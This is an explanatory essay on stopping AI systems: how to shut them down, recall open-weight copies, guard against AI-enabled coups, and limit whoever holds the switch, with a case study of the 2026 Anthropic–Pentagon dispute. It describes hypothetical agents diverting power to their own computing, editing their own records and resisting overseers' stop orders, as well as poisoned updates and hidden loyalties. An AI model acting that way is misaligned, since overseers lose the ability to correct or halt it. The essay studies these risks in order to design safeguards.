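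Perez describes an imaginary agent that controls a country's energy supply and diverts power to its own computing, which shuts down the desalination plants that provide most of the drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restore the water immediately, because the plants need days to return to full capacity. There is a partial precedent in Israel, where a bacterial bloom put most of the country's desalination capacity out of action in early September 2026.

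Stopping an AI system can itself disrupt services, as well as fail to end a disruption. The June 2026 directive disrupted businesses that relied on Fable 5, and a hospital that relied on a model to sort emergency patients would have more to lose. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service going without AI, enough to triage patients, authorize payments or supply water. He would also require the agency that orders stops to prepare to work without the systems it may have to shut down. Otherwise an official might hesitate to halt a dangerous model because their own office was using it.

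Such backups are expensive, and staff who never use them may forget how to. But they make every other shutdown mechanism more useful. If shutting off an AI system would close an emergency department, the person at the switch has a strong reason to wait for more evidence, however well the switch works.

#### Records and delays

Cutting the power can destroy or corrupt the records of what an agent did. The clinic manager would then have trouble finding out which orders to cancel, and investigators might never learn why the agent went wrong. An agent that can edit its own records could cause the same problem without a power cut. Perez recommends keeping copies of essential records where the agent cannot reach them. If the program sends each entry to a separate store as it works, people can stop the agent quickly and still have the evidence.

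He also wants the law to require a delay before some actions become final. A bank would hold a transfer before settling it, a hosting company would keep deleted data recoverable for a time, and an email provider would hold a message before sending it. At PocketOS, nobody had time to press a stop button, but the data would have been saved if the deletion had been reversible or if there had been a backup the agent couldn't reach.

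This may be the most practical of Perez's proposals, because it still helps when nobody notices the problem immediately. But it slows ordinary work, and a delay can itself be dangerous, for example when a hospital urgently needs to pay for medicine. Perez would therefore limit it to actions that could do enough harm to justify the wait, with exceptions for emergencies.

#### Starting again

A stopped system usually has to return to service eventually. The AI laws in Perez's survey don't specify who may allow this, but for the 737 MAX, aviation regulators made that decision. They grounded the aircraft before investigators had established the cause of the crashes, and lifted the ban 20 months later, once they had specified the corrections every aircraft needed before its next flight. The ban had no end date, so lifting it depended on evidence that the airlines could remove the danger.

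A better condition for restarting would have been proof that new agents could no longer communicate through the store. The second message board at OpenAI shows the risk of restarting without that proof.

Restarting an agent from a saved copy creates another difficulty. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a study of how agents recover after an interruption, stresses that restoring an agent doesn't restore the outside world. If the manager restored the clinic agent to a copy from that morning, the agent wouldn't remember ordering syringes and might order them again. Before restarting it, someone has to compare its records with those of the supplier and the bank.

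### Copies that nobody can recall

All of this assumes that someone knows where the system is running. With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, often nobody does. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers. When outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the old one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month, because it does not control other people's copies.

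Websites that distribute models can remove them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this is a significant obstacle for many casual users, but determined ones can still get a copy that somebody has stored or posted elsewhere. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that developers also cannot detect patterns of abuse in how people use these models or trace particular cases to their source, so even a developer willing to help may not know whom to contact.

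The developer normally controls two of the six places where an agent can be halted, the model's output and the model's servers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it themselves controls both instead. A cloud company could still close that person's account, though this may not stop someone who has their own computers. A bank or supplier could also refuse the agent's requests, but the person can look for another one.

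Training a model to accept shutdown would not solve this problem either. Casper and colleagues report that users have modified thousands of open-weight models to disable their safeguards, and that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards. Acceptance of shutdown would presumably be no harder to remove. At most, developers can hope to make harmful changes slow and expensive.

A closed model is easier to withdraw, but outsiders may struggle to confirm that it is gone. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. Perez notes that the order relied on the company's sworn statement that it had complied, because an outsider cannot easily verify that no copy remains.

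Open release has benefits, including for safety. Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's open release of R1 let independent researchers closely study a nearly state-of-the-art model. They propose releasing models in stages, so that a developer first gives people limited access, watches for unexpected uses, and can change its plans before publishing the weights. A developer that finds a serious danger in those early stages can still withdraw the model from everyone.

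## What happens if the holder of the switch misuses it

A developer that can withdraw a dangerous model from everyone can also, for its own reasons, withdraw a safe one or change how it behaves. An agent that never resists its operators adds all its abilities to the power they already have. Corrigibility researchers mostly assume that the people who control the switch mean well, so they have written little about what should happen when those people don't.

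### Coups that need fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. Past coups needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, who could refuse. AI systems that did their work would remove this check. The head of a state or company could make the systems loyal to one leader. Someone could also secretly train such a loyalty into systems that others use, or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself.

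Suppose a coup needs 100 people, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If obedient AI agents replace 90 of the people, that chance rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In reality, people influence each other's decisions to refuse, and a coup can survive a few refusals, but replacing people with obedient agents still clearly makes refusal less of an obstacle.

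An agent that is corrigible in Soares and colleagues' sense would suit a leader planning a coup, because it tolerates any change its programmers make. The leader could order the staff to remove its safeguards rather than having to defeat them. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, check them for hidden loyalties, and share access to the most capable systems among several institutions.

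A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempts such a coup also makes it easier for misaligned AI to take power. To seize control, the plotters have to trust AI systems, and they can't easily use people to keep those systems in check. If that is right, a safeguard against human plotters also gives some protection against misaligned AI.

### An agent that decides whom to obey

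Developers could instead build an agent that resists its overseers when it judges that they have no right to command it. The usual objection is that the agent may judge wrongly, and then nobody can correct it.

Suppose one stop order in 10,000 is illegitimate, and an agent resists any order it judges illegitimate. It recognizes 99% of the illegitimate orders but mistakes 1% of the proper ones for illegitimate. Out of a million orders, it would resist 99 illegitimate ones and 9,999 proper ones, so about 99% of its resistance would be a mistake. An agent with bad goals would also have a motive to judge its overseers illegitimate, and an attacker could show a well-meaning agent false evidence of a coup.

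These numbers aren't enough to decide the question, because one illegitimate order could do more harm than a hundred mistakes. But people who want to seize power mostly need their agents to act, and usually gain little if the agents stop. An agent can therefore refuse to take part in a power grab and still let anyone with the proper authority switch it off. If it refuses a proper order by mistake, people can do the work another way or retrain it.

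The exception is an agent that hinders the plotters, such as one that defends a network or audits payments. If it accepted every stop order, the plotters could shut it down just when people needed it. Its designers have to rely on controlling who can send the order.

Another weakness of refusal is that someone who can retrain an agent can train it to stop refusing. Refusal therefore protects people only from those who cannot alter the agent.

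### Stopping a system and redirecting it

The power to stop a system is different from the power to redirect it, which lets the holder give it a new goal by instruction or retraining. Thornley's shutdownable agent only has to accept being stopped, whereas Soares and colleagues want an agent to accept both.

The power to stop a system is usually safer than the power to retrain it. The harm from misusing a stop is limited to the loss of the system's benefits, because the holder can't turn its abilities against anyone. A stop is also easy to notice, while a retrained model may look the same as before to its users.

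Someone who can stop an AI system's individual actions can use that power to steer what it does. For example, an agent that buys equipment for a city might propose the best of ten bids. If an official halts each purchase until the agent proposes the bid from the official's cousin, the official has chosen the supplier without giving the agent any instructions. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend a single account. This limits disruption, but a government could also use it to suspend an opposition party's agents while leaving its own running. A switch that halts the whole system is harder to abuse in this way, though it interrupts more people.

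#### A threat to turn off the water

If people depend on an AI system, the holder of its off switch may be able to misuse the switch just by threatening to use it. Suppose a water company lets an AI system run its treatment plants and would need ten days to return to manual operation. Each day without water would do $5 million of damage. The firm that provides the system threatens to switch it off unless the region drops an investigation into the firm's prices. Refusing could lead to $50 million in losses, so the region may be better off giving in. The provider can make this threat without giving the system any new instruction.

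Now suppose the water company has kept enough trained staff to restore 80% of the supply at once and the rest within two days. The damage falls to $1 million a day for two days, so the provider can threaten a loss of at most $2 million. When the holder of the switch can only stop a system, safety therefore depends largely on how well people can manage without it. Perez proposes keeping a minimum service running without AI, mainly in case a stop fails or does harm, but this would also protect against this kind of blackmail.

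A threat to shut down an AI system is less convincing if the shutdown would also hurt the holder of the switch. A provider that shut down a system running a water supply would lose revenue and probably its other customers. A government that ordered the same shutdown would lose no sales, and might expect to be able to blame someone else for the loss of water.

The danger grows with the number of systems that one switch controls. Even Barnett and Scher, who want an international off switch for advanced AI, rate the risk that their plan leads to "bad lock-in", such as a lasting global dictatorship, as medium. They rate the same risk as high for a project in which the US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements. The US project would direct the most capable systems and could also stop everyone else's.

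### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon each accused the other of wanting too much control over an AI model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Claude Gov's terms of use barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

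Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on February 24, 2026. He told them that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" his department, and gave the company three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from military work, which would end the military's use of Claude. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions, which would let the military direct the model as it chose.

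Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon formally designated it a supply-chain risk on March 3, under two laws.

#### What the supplier could do

The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. It warned that Anthropic might try to disable Claude, or change its behavior, "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". That would be a serious danger if Anthropic held such a switch, but the court found undisputed evidence that it did not:

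| Power over Claude on Pentagon systems | Did Anthropic have it? |
|---|---|
| Shut down a deployed model | No |
| Alter a deployed model | No. It would have to train a new model to replace the old one |
| See what the military asked the model | No |
| Enforce its terms of use by technical means | No. They were only a contract |
| Train restrictions into the next model | Yes, but the Pentagon and cloud companies test each model before approving it |

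Michael repeated the warning about a shutdown in a March 17 declaration. By March 24 he had dropped it and was writing only about the risk in updates. The government later argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version. So Anthropic could not shut the model down, but it could influence how the next model behaved. Testing might miss a hidden flaw, although the government conceded that this was equally true of any other company's model.

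The Pentagon had a better argument about its own freedom to act. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two restrictions. The court treated this as an offer to relax the contract, but a commander who has to phone a supplier during an operation might reasonably think the supplier has a veto.

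#### Two rulings

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on August 27. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and she held that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on its contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it. The day after Hegseth made the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a new contract, which would be odd if the government suspected the company of sabotage. Lin left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from another supplier.

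On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority considers training Claude to refuse certain tasks a form of manipulation, whatever the company's motive. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

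By then the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court was satisfied that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates. The court also cited cases in which Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them.

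The two rulings interpret different laws, so both can stand, but they conflict over why the government acted. Lin found that the government retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the appeals court found "no causal connection" and attributed the designation to the failed contract talks. In a dissent quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

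On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) published *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* Morse predicted that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's models out of its contractors' military work.

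The majority was right that a developer keeps real power over a customer through models it has not yet trained. But every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the ruling could apply to any of them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether a cloud company would become a supply-chain risk by threatening to cut off a service over unpaid bills. The majority's reading is also hard to reconcile with the main safeguard against AI-enabled coups, which is to train models to refuse to help with them. An official who wanted that help could call the restriction a risk to national security.

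### Whose stop Claude should accept

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave, tries to combine refusal with acceptance of shutdown. The version published in January 2026 tells Claude not to undermine the ability of its principals (Anthropic, the businesses that build products on the model, and users) to correct, retrain or shut down their AI systems. If the principals disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. The constitution bases this on Anthropic's current legal responsibility for Claude, not on any special wisdom, and adds that a model that chose its own overseer would already be out of control.

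Claude may still refuse an order it considers wrong, even one from Anthropic. It must never help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. The constitution's reasoning, which resembles that of Davidson and his co-authors, is that past seizures of power needed many people's help, and Claude should act like one of the people who might refuse. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can still hold that person to account, and whether they are acting openly.

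If someone steals the model, or if Anthropic engages in extreme misconduct through its official processes, Claude should stop helping and become passive. Even then, it should not deceive, sabotage, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown.

Refusing to help without resisting correction is a sensible approach for an agent that may misjudge its overseers, because people can still correct a mistaken refusal. It protects much less against misconduct by Anthropic itself. A passive Claude would not resist if the company retrained it to cooperate, so the last protection has to come from people inside or outside the company. The constitution mentions internal mechanisms to keep Anthropic from misusing Claude, and an intention to strengthen them, but doesn't explain how they work. It acknowledges that Claude may fail to resist when resisting would have been right, a risk Anthropic considers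 worth taking while nobody can reliably verify an AI system's values.

The constitution also applies only to general-use Claude models, and Anthropic says that some specialized models don't fully fit it. Someone trying to become a dictator would probably be more interested in a specialized model built for military or intelligence work.

The opposite complaint is that a private company should not decide which uses of power are legitimate. Hegseth, attacking Anthropic's contract terms, objected to "unelected tech executives" having a say in military decisions. The objection is stronger against values trained into a model, since a customer can read a contract and decline to sign it. Publishing the constitution partly addresses this by showing customers what Anthropic intends, but they still have to test whether the model behaves that way.

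### Limits on the person at the switch

Since an agent can't reliably tell a good overseer from a bad one, much of the protection has to come from rules for the people who hold the switch. Each safeguard below makes a different kind of misuse harder.

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Different people stop the system and alter it | One person halting a system, rewriting it and restarting it | Both may answer to the same boss |
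| Records that the holder cannot edit | Secret changes to the system | They reveal misuse only afterwards, and only if somebody reads them |
| Stops that expire unless someone justifies them again | Using a long outage as a threat | A short outage may be harmful enough, or a dangerous system may restart |
| Review by a court or other independent body | Stops without good evidence | The review may take months |
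| Outside approval before anyone disables a shutdown mechanism | Making a harmful system impossible to stop | Approval may delay an urgent repair |

In the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, rules separating duties did little when the same person could fill both roles and nobody objected in time. The department's own regulations required the Under Secretary for Intelligence to assess the risk before a designation, which would have kept the assessment separate from the contract talks. Instead Michael, who was leading those talks, wrote the assessment himself, one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation. The law also required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that his letters to congressional committees contained no such explanation, and Congress did not ask for one.

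Lin could compare Michael's two declarations with his emails to Anthropic because all of them were in evidence, and the contradictions between them helped decide the case. A court would have trouble distinguishing a safety measure from a reprisal without access to similar records of who changed an AI system and when.

Court review helped, but its speed varied. The California court suspended the government's measures within a month. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the second designation, citing the war then under way, and did not rule on it until late September. A business that depended on a halted model might not survive that long. Time limits are a useful addition to court review because they require the holder to justify a stop before a judge can hear the case.

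Some uses of the switch need stricter safeguards than others. A wrongful halt is usually the easiest mistake to reverse, so one person on duty should be able to halt the system, provided that the halt soon expires and essential services have a backup. Altering the system should require the agreement of people who don't report to one another, as with the shared keys proposed for AI chips, because the change may be hard to see and may outlast the person who made it. Disabling the shutdown mechanism needs the strictest safeguards, because it can take away everyone else's chance to correct a mistake. The holder should need an outsider's consent to disable it, except for repairs made while the system is switched off.
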